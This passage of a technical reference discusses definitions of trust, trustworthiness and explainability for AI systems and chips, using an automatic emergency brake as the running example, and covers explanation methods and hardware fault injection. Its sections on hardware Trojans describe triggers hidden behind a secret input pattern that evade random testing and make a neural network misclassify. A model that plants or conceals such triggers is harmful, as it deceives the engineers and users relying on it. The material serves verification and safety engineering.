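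This definition resembles the one by Kästner and colleagues, but a system can meet one and not the other. A poor brake might verifiably meet expectations that are too low. Objective evidence can also be unavailable to the person concerned. If a manufacturer keeps sound test results secret, the brake may well satisfy the ISO/IEC definition, but the results give a customer no justification for believing that it works.

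*What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of the AI standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, quotes an earlier ISO/IEC report that defines trust as the degree to which a user or other stakeholder has confidence that a system will behave as intended. Avižienis and colleagues would count an engineer's reluctant use of the only available camera as trust, but under this definition the engineer might have very little trust in the camera.

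Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, also treat trust as an attitude. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They focus mainly on calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust.

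If a brake avoids 60% of night-time collisions, as in AAA's tests, a driver who expects it to avoid nearly all of them overtrusts it, and one who expects it to avoid almost none distrusts it. Drivers can also be right on average but make too few distinctions. Lee and See describe trust as having poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, as when a driver trusts the brake equally by day and by night. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular component or occasion. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) also treats it as part of appropriate trust. For example, a driver might trust a car to brake for vehicles ahead but not for pedestrians.

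*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) separates trust, a person's willingness to rely on a system in a risky situation, from reliance, which is a decision or action. The accepted dependence of the 2004 taxonomy is closer to reliance. An emergency brake rarely acts, so reliance on it is hard to observe. A driver mostly relies on it by paying less attention to the road. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* also lists two meanings of trustworthiness: a property that leads people to trust a system, and a property that justifies their trust. Only the second meaning is useful in a safety case, because a reassuring dashboard display could lead people to trust a system without justifying that trust.

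Calibration makes sense between components too. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (Speith, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes trust as the goal that a user's or component's dependence on another component should fit that component's trustworthiness. For the controller with a radar cross-check, an engineer can calculate how much dependence fits. Suppose the controller may miss at most 0.5% of pedestrians and there is good evidence that the detector misses 3.2%. The highest acceptable value of 1 − c is then 0.5/3.2, or about 0.16, so the radar must catch at least 84% of the pedestrians the detector misses. If it can't, the remaining options from Avižienis and colleagues' advice are to improve the detector or make the controller depend on it less.

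### When a trusted chip is not dependable

In hardware security, a trusted chip is one that nobody has tampered with in design or manufacture. Chip designers often send their designs to a separate manufacturer, and very few companies or government agencies can check a modern chip by physical inspection. Speith and colleagues report fears that a hostile manufacturer could add a hidden kill switch to military hardware or manipulate AI accelerators. One response is "trusted manufacturing", or keeping production in domestic factories. Partly because of such fears, the United States has pledged 52 billion dollars to domestic chip-making, and the European Union has pledged 43 billion euros.

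A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. In *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, Islam, Tabassum and colleagues (2025) warn that a Trojan can leak data, deny service or corrupt the operation of a running chip. They also describe attacks that make a neural network misclassify chosen inputs while it still appears to work.

Ordinary testing can miss a Trojan. Suppose someone adds a circuit to the accelerator that sets an output to zero whenever 64 particular input bits match a secret pattern. A random input has one chance in 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, of matching it. Testing 10¹⁵ random inputs would have only about a 0.005% chance of revealing the Trojan. But anyone who knows the pattern and can feed data to the chip can trigger it.

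A chip with a Trojan fails the security test, but it might still run for years without a wrong answer. If the Trojan only leaks the network's weights to a competitor, the brake will work normally. Whether a chip with a dormant Trojan "works properly" in Kästner and colleagues' sense depends on whether the context includes attackers. Even if the context doesn't include them, a buyer who learns that someone has altered the chip loses much of the justification for relying on it.

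The reverse is probably more common. A chip that nobody has tampered with can contain an accidental design mistake, wear out early or suffer bit flips from particle strikes. It can also work correctly but run an inaccurate neural network. Jan Albrecht of Fraunhofer ENAS, a German research institute, defines trustworthy electronics more broadly, as electronics that do exactly what their developers designed them to do over a long period. This definition excludes chips that have been tampered with or wear out early, but it still includes chips with mistakes in their design.

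Some chips can provide evidence that they are in their intended state. Islam and colleagues describe how Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, does this through attestation, which provides cryptographic proof that programs are running in a "trusted and uncompromised state". The proof starts from a hardware root of trust, a small part of the chip on which all the other security checks rely. If that part is faulty or malicious, the other checks may be worthless. Anyone who accepts the proof therefore also accepts almost total dependence on the root of trust, which is close to what "trust" means in the 2004 taxonomy. Attestation also provides no evidence about the network's accuracy, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in five can still pass it.

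### Who says "trustability"

No standard appears to define trustability. The committee's matrix covers twenty published and planned ISO/IEC documents and includes trust and trustworthiness, but not trustability. Hardware researchers don't seem to have an established use for the term either. Speith and colleagues list trust and trustworthiness as separate goals for chips, without adding a third term. *Ethical Considerations and Trustworthy Industrial AI Systems*, by Vermesan, De Luca and colleagues, gives fifteen requirements for industrial AI, and trustability is not among them. It uses "trustworthy" quite narrowly, to mean that others can verify a system's identity and that the system reports vulnerabilities immediately.

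Trustability has a precise meaning in software testing. Howden and Huang (1995), in *Software Trustability Analysis*, used it for the degree of confidence that a program contains no faults. They based it on detectability, the probability that a testing method will find faults if there are any. For example, suppose half of all comparable programs contain a fault, and a test method exposes a faulty program 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a program that passes has about a 91% probability of being free of faults (0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)).

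Trustability is more specific than trustworthiness, but it does not suit a learned detector. A network that misses a few per cent of pedestrians almost certainly contains faults in the 2004 sense, so its trustability would be close to zero even if it were good enough for its purpose.

Jannel and Tallant (2026), in *Trustability and trustworthiness*, use "trustability" for the philosophical question of whether an AI system is the kind of thing people can trust. Some philosophers argue that trusting someone involves expecting goodwill or moral commitment from them, and that we can only rely on a machine. *Exploring the landscape of trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports one reply, that people rely on the technology but trust its supplier. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Trusting*, accept that trust in AI differs from trust between people, but argue that "trustworthy AI"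 can still have its own meaning, based on reliability and values such as fairness and transparency.

This dispute matters for deciding who is responsible after an accident, because talk of trusting the car can divert attention from the company that built it. It matters little to the engineering definitions, since accepted dependence doesn't require goodwill. Outside these two specialised uses, "trustworthiness" is a clearer word than "trustability" for a system's fitness to be trusted, which is what an engineer using either word means.

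### Four difficult cases

Suppose a supplier delivers an excellent detector without test results. At least from the car manufacturer's point of view, it doesn't count as trustworthy under Kästner and colleagues' definition or ISO/IEC's, or as dependable under the original definition of dependability, because the manufacturer can't distinguish it from a bad detector that also comes without results.

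A road worker who steps out at night in reflective strips may be confident that an approaching car will brake automatically. If the car is one of the models that failed the IIHS trials, the worker is trusting a braking system that isn't trustworthy in this context. The worker might still have good grounds for confidence, such as the model's excellent record with pedestrians in ordinary clothes. Good grounds for trusting a system therefore don't guarantee that it is trustworthy.

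Luck causes more trouble for the definitions. The simplest kind is a short run of good results. If its misses are independent, a detector that misses one pedestrian in twenty has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of detecting ten in a row. Such a run makes an unreliable detector look reliable, though more testing will probably reveal that it isn't.

A harder case is a detector that is reliable for reasons unconnected with the evidence. Suppose an assessor reads a sound test report on a network that uses high-precision numbers, but the car runs an untested version rounded to 8 bits, which nobody has mentioned to the assessor. By luck, the rounded version works just as well. The brake works properly, and the assessor is justified in believing so, at least on the view of justification that Kästner and colleagues adopt, which concerns the reasons available to the person. Their definition therefore seems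 to count the brake as trustworthy. Most engineers would disagree, because the next rounded network might be much worse and the same report would not reveal the difference. ISO/IEC's demand for verifiable performance handles the case better, provided that the evidence has to concern the version in the car.

The last case is trust without an alternative. If only one factory can make a particular chip, a carmaker has to depend on it or do without the chip. Avižienis and colleagues, who define trust as accepted dependence, count this as unwilling trust. In human-factors terms it would be reliance, possibly with no trust at all. "Accepted" fits a pedestrian even less well, since pedestrians never chose the car or its brake and can hardly avoid crossing roads. Widespread use is poor evidence of trustworthiness when people have no other choice.

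### What a requirement can ask for

An engineer can write a checkable requirement for trustworthiness by naming the context, the person and the evidence. For SMIRK it might read: "On rural roads in clear daylight, the detector shall miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The developer shall give the safety assessor the test images, the results, and a record showing that the tested network is identical to the installed one." The record is meant to rule out the lucky 8-bit network. A security requirement could add evidence about where and how the manufacturer made the chip.

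Many of the characteristics that make up trustworthiness can be tested separately. The European Defence Agency defines such properties and provides metrics for them. For robustness, it suggests introducing errors, simulating attacks, and measuring delays, errors and deviations.

However, no test can directly establish that a belief is justified. Kästner and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that it was still unclear how to assess trustworthiness reliably. In practice, the developer and the assessor have to agree beforehand on what evidence will be enough, and the system meets the requirement if that evidence exists. If they agree on weak evidence, a system can meet the requirement without being trustworthy.

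Engineers can also check trust between components, at least as Avižienis and colleagues define it. A requirement can limit 1 − c to at most 0.16, and engineers can test the radar on pedestrians the camera misses.

A developer can't guarantee to meet the requirement "Drivers shall trust the brake". Researchers can measure drivers' confidence with a questionnaire, but that confidence depends on advertising, earlier experience, friends' opinions and personality as well as on the brake. High confidence isn't necessarily desirable either, since drivers who trust a poor brake are in more danger than those who don't. A developer can more sensibly promise to tell drivers what the brake can't do and to test whether they have understood, for instance by asking whether it works in the dark. Experiments are needed to find out whether drivers then rely on the brake to the right degree.

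## What it means to explain a model or a chip

A useful definition of explainability has to specify who should understand what about a system. For example, a carmaker explains something about its emergency brake if it tells drivers that the brake may not work in the dark and checks that they have understood. This doesn't explain how the neural network finds pedestrians, which most drivers probably don't want to know.

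Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, define explainability for software engineers. They reviewed 229 papers from several disciplines and settled the wording in a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists. In their definition, an aspect of a system is explainable to an addressee in a given context if and only if some explainer can give the addressee information that enables them to understand that aspect in that context.

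No system is simply "explainable" on this view. The answer can change with any of the six slots, as it does for the pedestrian brake when different people ask about it:

| Addressee | Aspect | Context | Explainer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why the network misses people in reflective strips | Debugging, with weeks to spare and full access to the network | An analysis program | Heat maps of the missed images, and similar images from the training data |
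| Safety assessor | How often the detector misses pedestrians, and where | Review before the car goes on sale | The development team | Test results for each distance, outfit and light level |
| Driver | What the brake can't do | Before driving the car | The manual or a salesperson | A few plain sentences |
| Crash investigator | Why the brake did not act in one particular crash | Afterwards, with whatever the car recorded | The manufacturer's engineers | Camera images, detections, scores and brake commands, in order |

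Chazette and colleagues also count the people a system affects among those with an interest in explanations. For the brake, that includes pedestrians, who have the most at stake but usually have less access to this information than anyone else.

The explainer doesn't have to be part of the system. An earlier definition, in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), allows another system or a human expert to do the explaining, but someone or something must be able to produce the explanation, not just show that one exists in theory. SMIRK's networks don't explain their outputs. SMIRK is still explainable to a safety assessor with respect to its miss rate, because its developers published the test results and the argument built on them, but it is much less explainable to anyone who asks why it missed a particular child.

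Having the information isn't enough either. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a report from a research seminar, gives the example of a navigation system that chooses an odd-looking detour because of an accident on the motorway. The complete log of traffic messages also records the accident, but few drivers would find it there. Similarly, SMIRK's 7.5 million parameters and a camera image are enough for a computer to reproduce a detection, but they don't explain it to anyone.

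Chazette and colleagues see an advantage in tying the definition of explainability to understanding, which researchers can measure with questionnaires and usability tests. A good test for the developer would be to predict which new images the network will miss. The driver might be asked whether the brake works at night.

### When an explanation comes, and whether it is true

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four existing definitions, including this one, and combines them. It separates the explaining system from the system being explained and gives each its own context, so an explanation can come before, during or after the event. In the paper's example, a smart coffee machine refuses an order, and the customer later learns from an app that the machine was being cleaned.

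An explanation given during emergency braking is of little use. In the earlier example, the car has about two seconds before it must brake fully, and a driver reading a message during that time is not watching the road. Chazette and colleagues list distraction in critical situations as a safety risk of explanations, although they also list ways explanations improve safety.

The 2021 definition doesn't explicitly require an explanation to be true. Even if nobody can really understand something on the basis of a falsehood, a questionnaire that asks people whether they feel informed won't show whether they understand it or only think they do. Leue and colleagues therefore also require the information to be provably correct and to contribute measurably to understanding.

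They consider provable correctness achievable because they have in mind systems that engineers build from explicit models. A learned detector is different because, although its weights describe its arithmetic exactly, nobody has a proven account of how that arithmetic relates to heads, legs or reflective strips. If explanations must be provably correct, hardly any explanation of a missed pedestrian would qualify. For such systems, it seems more practical to ask how closely an explanation matches the model's computation, which allows for degrees.

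### Neighbouring terms

The current international definition, in ISO/IEC's technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), describes explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". An older definition, from the 2022 vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, is still in circulation. According to Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, that definition counts a system as explainable if it can express the main factors behind its results in a form people can understand. The 2025 definition does not require the explanation to come from the system itself.

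Both definitions are narrower than the one by Chazette and colleagues because they cover only reasons or influences. SMIRK's published miss rates help an assessor understand its performance, but they are not reasons for anything the detector did.

ISO/IEC treats publishing a model's weights as a matter of transparency, which its 2025 standard ISO/IEC 12792 describes as the property that "stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". Explainability is about whether they understand that information. A manufacturer could be very open about a network that nobody understands, for example by publishing every weight. Researchers also use "transparent" to describe the model itself. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls a model transparent if it is understandable by itself, so publishing the weights of SMIRK's detector wouldn't make it transparent in this sense.

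The same paper defines interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model, how much sense it makes to an observer, and explainability as an active one, which covers anything the model does to clarify its workings. The new specification uses "explainability" as an umbrella term for both. A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft keeps a separate term, intrinsic interpretability, for a model that "holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible way". A note adds that a structure of millions of parameters usually does not meet this condition, even for someone with full access to it.

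Traceability means being able to follow a result back to its origins. The first section of this reference used the term for the path from a requirement to a line of code. In operation, it means the path from an event on the road to the image, software version and command behind it. ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard in preparation, requires log designs to support traceability, according to VDE, the German electrical engineering association. Guidelines from the European project PANELFIT list traceability and explainability as separate principles within one requirement. A perfect log would show the crash investigator that the detector gave a pedestrian a score of 0.2, but not why the score was so low.

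### Four explanations of a toy detector

The main methods for explaining a model's outputs are easiest to compare on a detector small enough to check by hand. Suppose it examines two patches of an image, one where a pedestrian's head should be and one where the legs should be. It scores the image 0.9 if it finds a head, legs or both, and 0.1 if it finds neither. As in SMIRK, a score of 0.448 or more counts as a detection.

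This detector is readable by design. Its complete rule fits in one sentence, and anyone can apply it without a computer, which ISO/IEC's draft calls simulatability. SMIRK's time-to-collision check is also simulatable. For images, however, a readable rule usually leaves the difficult part to another component. Here, that component would have to find heads and legs among the pixels, and in practice it would probably be another neural network.

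For a model that isn't readable, developers can build an explanation after training, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Feature attribution is one such method. It assigns each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output, and for images the result is typically a heat map. A simple version hides one part at a time and records how far the score drops. (Layer-wise relevance propagation, which returns in the section on fault-tolerant chips, instead works backwards through the network's layers.)

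When an image shows both the head and the legs, the score is 0.9. Hiding either one leaves the score at 0.9, because the other is enough. The method therefore assigns both patches a contribution of zero, although the score depends only on them. Both measurements are correct, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude from them that the detector ignores heads and legs.

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one around a single input. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, produces many variants of the input, runs them through the original model and fits a simple formula to the results. The toy detector has only four variants. If h and l are 1 when the head and the legs are visible and 0 when they are hidden, the best-fitting linear formula is

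score ≈ 0.3 + 0.4h + 0.4l.

(LIME normally gives more weight to variants that resemble the original, but here all four count equally.)

| Head | Legs | Detector's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The surrogate correctly shows that both patches matter equally, and it reaches the same decision as the detector in all four cases. But each of its scores is off by 0.2, and it misrepresents how the detector combines the patches. According to the surrogate, hiding the legs lowers the score by 0.4, but the detector's score doesn't actually change. An engineer who relied on the surrogate while raising the threshold to 0.8 would expect the detector to start missing half-hidden pedestrians, but it would still find them.

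A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output, usually the smallest such change. Hiding either patch alone doesn't change the toy detector's output, so the smallest change is to hide both. This explanation shows the redundancy that attribution missed and the surrogate obscured. But it explains only one image and doesn't indicate how the detector would respond to others, such as an image of a cyclist.

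Counterfactuals suit crash investigators, who often want to know what made the difference, such as whether the detector would have found the road worker without the reflective strips. Engineers can remove the strips from the recorded image and run the detector again, though an edited image may contain artefacts that no camera would produce. IIHS did something similar on a test track by changing the dummy's outfit. This kind of test can show that a change matters without showing how it affects the computation, and IIHS still couldn't establish why two of the cars failed.

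### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. The toy surrogate is only partly faithful. It matches all of the detector's decisions, but it adds up two contributions where the detector needs only one. Different computations can produce the same decisions, so agreement with a model's outputs is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may seem.

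In ISO/IEC's draft, an explanation can be either a rationale or a justification, as long as it is expressed in an understandable way. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification gives information sufficient for choosing that decision, without assuming anything about which causes actually affected it.

Suppose the dashboard displays "Braked for pedestrian" after an emergency stop, and there was a pedestrian. The message is a good justification for the stop and may be all the driver needs. But the network might have responded to the pedestrian's long shadow. A developer who took the message for the network's rationale would expect the brake to work equally well at noon, when the shadow is shorter. An unfaithful explanation is particularly dangerous when it is plausible, because nobody has a reason to check it.

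A printout of every multiplication in the network would be perfectly faithful, but too long to be useful to any of the four people in the first table. Any explanation short enough to understand leaves something out, so the practical problem is to choose omissions that don't mislead the addressee about the aspect in question.

A faithful explanation also does not show that a decision was good. ITI (2022), an association of technology companies, notes that explainability is meant to answer why a system made a decision, not to argue that the decision was optimal. For example, a faithful explanation of why a braking system missed a pedestrian might reveal that its network treats reflective strips as road furniture. This would be useful to the developer, but the brake would be no safer until someone retrained the network.

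The table for the toy detector lists every possible input, so an unfaithful explanation is easy to spot. No such table exists for a network that takes camera images, and researchers have to test its explanations indirectly.

### An explanation can be wrong about the chip

An explanation may describe the trained model accurately but not what the chip in the car computed. In the left column of the four-cell array, the first input contributes 6 and the second 8, for a total of 14. With the stuck bit described earlier, the first input contributes only 4. A program that analyses the model on an office computer, which doesn't have the fault, will still attribute 6 to the first input, so a crash investigator who relies on it could be misled about what the chip computed.

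Speith and colleagues argue that explaining software isn't enough. They adopt Chazette and colleagues' definition of explainability and point out that X, the aspect of the system being explained, can be the hardware. They call this Explainable Hardware (XHW) and conclude that a system is truly explainable only if its hardware is.

This conclusion goes further than the definition supports. Explainability is relative to an aspect, so a driver can understand that the brake is unreliable at night without knowing anything about its chip. The argument from trustworthiness is more convincing. A brake works properly only if its chip does, so a justified belief that the brake works properly requires grounds for believing that the chip does too. Those grounds could come from an explanation or from a test certificate that the reader doesn't understand in detail.

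Chips are opaque for three reasons, according to Speith and colleagues, who adapt a classification from research on machine learning:

- Most people lack the expertise, and the complexity can defeat experts too. Apple's M1 Ultra has 114 billion transistors.
- Designers describe what a chip should do in a high-level language, and software then turns the description into a circuit. For complex circuits this software gives a different result on every run, so even the designers don't know the final circuit in detail.
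- Companies deliberately obscure their designs to protect their investment.

Publishing the design would remove much of the secrecy but do little about the other two. A car company without chip engineers would not understand the M1 Ultra any better if it had the plans.

The framework distinguishes five groups of people with an interest in a chip: designers, manufacturers, system integrators, policymakers and watchdogs, and end users. For the brake, the system integrator would be the company that builds the accelerator into the braking computer, and the driver would be an end user. The framework also lists eight goals that explanations might serve: safety, accountability, debuggability, legal compliance, security, verifiability, trustworthiness and trust. An approach supplies information that improves someone's understanding, and that understanding helps to achieve the goal.

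Since nobody had developed methods specifically for explaining hardware, Speith and colleagues collected five existing practices that might do the job:

| Approach | What it involves | What someone could learn about the braking chip |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted manufacturing | Keeping production in domestic factories | Who made the chip, and under what controls |
| Standards and certifications | Setting minimum requirements and checking compliance | That the chip and its production meet a known standard |
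| Open hardware | Publishing designs, tools and manufacturing techniques | How the circuit works |
| Testing and verification | Simulation, tests and mathematical proof | Which checks the chip has passed |
| Physical analysis | Examining finished chips, sometimes destroying them | Whether the circuit contains unauthorised changes, and how it behaves outside its specified conditions |

Only open hardware and physical analysis reveal much about how a chip works inside. The other three mostly provide evidence about where the chip came from or how well it performs. They count as explanations under Chazette and colleagues' definition, which allows performance as an aspect. A certificate would hardly qualify under ISO/IEC's wording, which emphasises reasons for behaviour.

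### What 18 hardware experts thought

Speith and colleagues tried out the framework in an online survey of 18 hardware experts, most of them designers and manufacturers. They recruited people they knew professionally and asked them to suggest others. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how important each goal is to each group, how applicable each approach is to each group, and how useful each approach is for each goal.

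The experts thought that manufacturers have little need for explanations. A factory can check whether its chips work without understanding what they are for. The experts rated open hardware and trusted manufacturing as well suited to creating trust and trustworthiness, but hardly applicable to most groups other than manufacturers. Both approaches are part of the strategy behind the European Chips Act, and Speith and colleagues think the Act's ambitions may not match what would help people in practice.

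The approaches served end users least well. The experts considered safety, trust and trustworthiness relevant to end users, but rated no approach as even moderately applicable to them. Standards and certifications scored highest, averaging 2.6 out of 5.

These figures are weak evidence about drivers. Hardware experts were guessing what other people need, as Speith and colleagues acknowledge, and no end user took part. With only 18 participants from overlapping professional circles, small differences between averages mean very little. The three questions required 105 ratings, and the median participant finished the whole survey in 19 minutes, which allows at most eleven seconds per rating. The survey shows, as intended, that the framework can reveal gaps worth studying, but it didn't test whether any approach helps anyone understand a chip.

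The low score for end users is still plausible, since a driver can do little with a circuit diagram. Speith and colleagues suggest hardware labels modelled on nutrition labels. A label could show drivers how thoroughly the braking chip was tested, which is probably the only thing about it that most of them care about.

For engineers, they propose borrowing methods from machine learning. A system integrator who sees a wrong output could look for a counterfactual, a change in the input that would correct the output. Designers could vary a chip's inputs and fit a LIME-style surrogate to its outputs. This might help with ordinary design mistakes, but it has a serious weakness against sabotage. The Trojan described earlier acts only when 64 input bits match a secret pattern, so the designers' samples would almost certainly never trigger it, and the surrogate would describe the chip as if it had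 no Trojan.

### RE-TRUSTING and the other meaning of "explaining" hardware

The French research project RE-TRUSTING uses "explaining" in a different sense. In the project description by INL, the Lyon nanotechnology institute that coordinated it, explaining AI hardware "means ensuring that the hardware is error-free" and that the hardware neither reduces the accuracy of the AI's predictions nor biases its decisions. The project brought together three research institutes and the electronics company Thales, and was planned to run for 42 months from early 2022.

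The statement lacks several parts of Chazette and colleagues' definition. It names no addressee, no information to pass on and nothing that anyone should come to understand. Ensuring that hardware works correctly is normally called verification or, where the hardware has to cope with faults, fault tolerance. Explaining hardware is also a separate goal, since a chip could pass every check while its owner has no idea how it works, and an engineer could explain in full detail why a broken chip fails.

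"Error-free" is also a demanding standard as Avižienis and colleagues define "error", since a particle strike can cause an error even in a perfectly made chip. The rest of the project's formula is more realistic, because many errors never affect the detector's decisions.

The planned work could still have produced explanations along the way. RE-TRUSTING set out to develop fault models, which describe how a chip can go wrong, and to analyse the resulting failures. If such an analysis showed that a flipped sign bit in one layer makes the detector miss pedestrians, and the car's log recorded a memory error just before a crash, the investigator would have the start of an explanation. Speith and colleagues include testing and verification among their five approaches for a similar reason, because the results give people information about the chip.

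INL's description announces these analyses but reports no results, so it doesn't show whether they helped anyone understand a chip. Such work doesn't have to be called "explaining", and IEEE CEDA's *Trustworthy AI*, the abstract of a talk on AI accelerators, describes a very similar concern without the word. It argues that designers have studied how to move data through systolic arrays efficiently but have neglected how the choice of data movement affects the array's resilience to hardware faults. An engineer who finds "explainable hardware" in a contract should therefore ask whether the customer wants a chip that has passed certain tests or an account of the chip that a particular person can follow, because a supplier could deliver either one without the other.

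## Measuring how hardware faults affect a neural network

Factory tests can show that a braking chip works when it leaves the production line, but not what happens if it fails on the road. To predict that, engineers need to know how often faults occur and what share of them change the pedestrian detector's output. The fault rate depends largely on physics and manufacturing. The share that change the output depends on the network as well as the chip, so engineers measure it by fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults while the network runs.

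### Particle strikes, defects and ageing

Soft errors come mostly from particles. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) explains that, at ground level, neutrons from cosmic rays collide with the silicon or react with boron in the chip, and radioactive traces in the chip's materials emit alpha particles. A strike can change a bit without damaging the chip.

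The upset rate depends on the memory technology. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) uses 20.49 FIT (failures per billion hours) per megabit for memory in 16-nanometre chips. With 8-bit weights, the 7.5 million parameters of SMIRK's detector fill 60 megabits. This much memory would have about 1,230 upsets per billion hours, or one per car every 93 years of operation. A million of these cars driving at once would together have more than one upset an hour.

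Other estimates are much higher. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues quote a 10% chance of at least one bit flip per month for a network with over ten million parameters. At the 16-nanometre rate, the chance for ten million 32-bit parameters would be only about 0.5%. A safety analysis therefore needs the bit-flip rate of the specific memory used in the car.

Manufacturing defects, such as short circuits and poor contacts, cause permanent faults. Factories generally discard safety-critical chips found to have such faults, but ageing can cause new faults in cars already on the road, according to *Special Session* (Kundu, Basu and colleagues, 2021). Ageing can also make memory cells unstable. When thousands of multipliers switch at once, the supply voltage can dip far enough to flip a bit or delay a signal.

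Engineers can't simulate the physics of every transistor, so they use fault models, which are simple rules for what goes wrong. A bit flip represents the effect of a particle strike or voltage dip, where one bit changes once and the circuit works normally afterwards. A stuck-at fault represents a defect or wear that permanently holds a bit or wire at 0 or 1, like the input bit that turned a 3 into a 2 in the four-cell array. In a delay fault, the circuit produces the right value too late.

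*Thales* (2022) describes a common shortcut for simulating faults in accelerators: flip a single bit in a flip-flop (a small circuit that holds one bit between clock cycles) and assume that the larger memories have their own protection. The flipped bit also has to represent faults in the arithmetic circuits, and newer evidence suggests that it represents them poorly. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports the results of injecting faults into individual logic gates of a production-class GPU, a graphics chip of the kind that runs many neural networks. Some results became zero, infinity or "not a number", and when bits flipped, usually more than one did. The wrong values also recurred at regular intervals that matched the groups of calculations the chip runs together.

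### One flipped bit in a weight

A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number E, and 23 fraction bits f. Its value is normally

(−1)ˢ × 1.f × 2^(E − 127).

The weight 0.5 has s = 0, E = 126 and a fraction of zero. One flipped bit can leave it practically unchanged or make it astronomically large:

| Flipped bit | Role | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
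| 0 | Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 22 | Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| 23 | Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| 29 | Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 30 | Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 31 | Sign | −0.5 |

Weights between 1 and 2 are at even greater risk, because flipping bit 30 turns them into "not a number". Almost any arithmetic with that value gives "not a number" again, so the error can spread through the whole network.

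Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues saw both effects in a network of 31 million parameters that labels every pixel of a driving scene. Flips in bit 30 caused most of the damage. For one small set of parameters in the last layer, the team calculated in advance that such a flip would change 37% of the pixel labels on average. They measured 34% when they injected the faults, so the mechanism seems well understood, at least for those parameters.

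An 8-bit whole number has no exponent, so flipping one bit can change it by at most 128. The bottom right cell of the four-cell array stores the weight 5 as 00000101. Its column should compute −12 + 2 × 5 = −2, which the next function replaces with zero.

| Flipped bit | 5 becomes | Column total | Next layer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Lowest | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Second-highest | 69 | 126 | 63 |
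| Highest (sign) | −123 | −258 | 0 |

(The 63 is 126 after the one-bit shift.) The largest error in the weight does no harm here, but a smaller one does. A different input could reverse this result, so the position of the bit isn't enough to predict the damage.

On average, flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight does more harm than flipping any other bit. When Kundu and colleagues flipped random sign bits in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, it took 250 flips in every layer to lower accuracy by one or two percentage points. In a similar network that classifies pictures of clothing, it took only 40 per layer.

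### From software to the particle beam

Engineers can inject faults at several levels, from the trained network down to the silicon. Rech (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, compares most of them:

| Method | Realism | Cost | What engineers can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change weights or layer outputs in software | Low, because it ignores how the chip does the work | Lowest, often a few hours | Every layer's output, but no chip crashes |
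| Change values in a program running on a real chip | Better, but hidden parts such as the scheduler stay out of reach | Hours to days | Wrong outputs and crashes |
| Flip bits in a simulation of the chip's registers | High for registers | Hundreds of hours for a small program on a GPU | Every register in every clock cycle |
| Inject faults into simulated logic gates or circuits | Higher still | Weeks for a small circuit | The path of a fault from gate to output |
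| Put the running chip in a particle beam | Highest | Scarce time at a few facilities | Mostly final outputs and crashes, not where the fault began |

The way faults are injected can change the conclusion of a test. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024), Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues tested three software protections on three image classifiers. They flipped bits in the weights, and separately imposed stuck-at faults on the registers and arithmetic units of a real GPU. At most 10% of the weight faults changed the classifier's answer, compared with up to 31% of the GPU faults. In one network, up to 47.5% of register faults crashed or hung the program, which never happened with weight faults. The ranking of the protections also changed with the type of fault, so a developer who had tested only the weights might have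 chosen the wrong protection.

The weight tests took about 3 hours and the GPU tests about 96. The difference in computation was smaller than the difference in time, because the weight tests ran on a six-node cluster and the GPU tests on a single workstation.

In 2022, gate-level simulation of a whole GPU seemed infeasible to Rech, partly because no gate-level description was public. The 2026 GPU campaign took more than three million simulator hours. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which describes an accelerator for satellites, reports 100,000 gate-level fault injections per scenario. These tests used smaller layers than the paper's other tests to keep the time manageable.

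Rech addresses the trade-off by combining methods. Beam tests and register simulations show what real faults look like, and a fast software tool then injects those fault patterns into full-sized networks. This seems sensible for a pedestrian detector, which is too large to simulate gate by gate for thousands of images.

### How many injections are enough

SMIRK's detector has 60 million weight bits if it uses 8-bit weights, and any of them could flip during any image. Engineers therefore test a random sample. If there are N possible faults, the number of injections they need is

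n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t²p(1 − p))),

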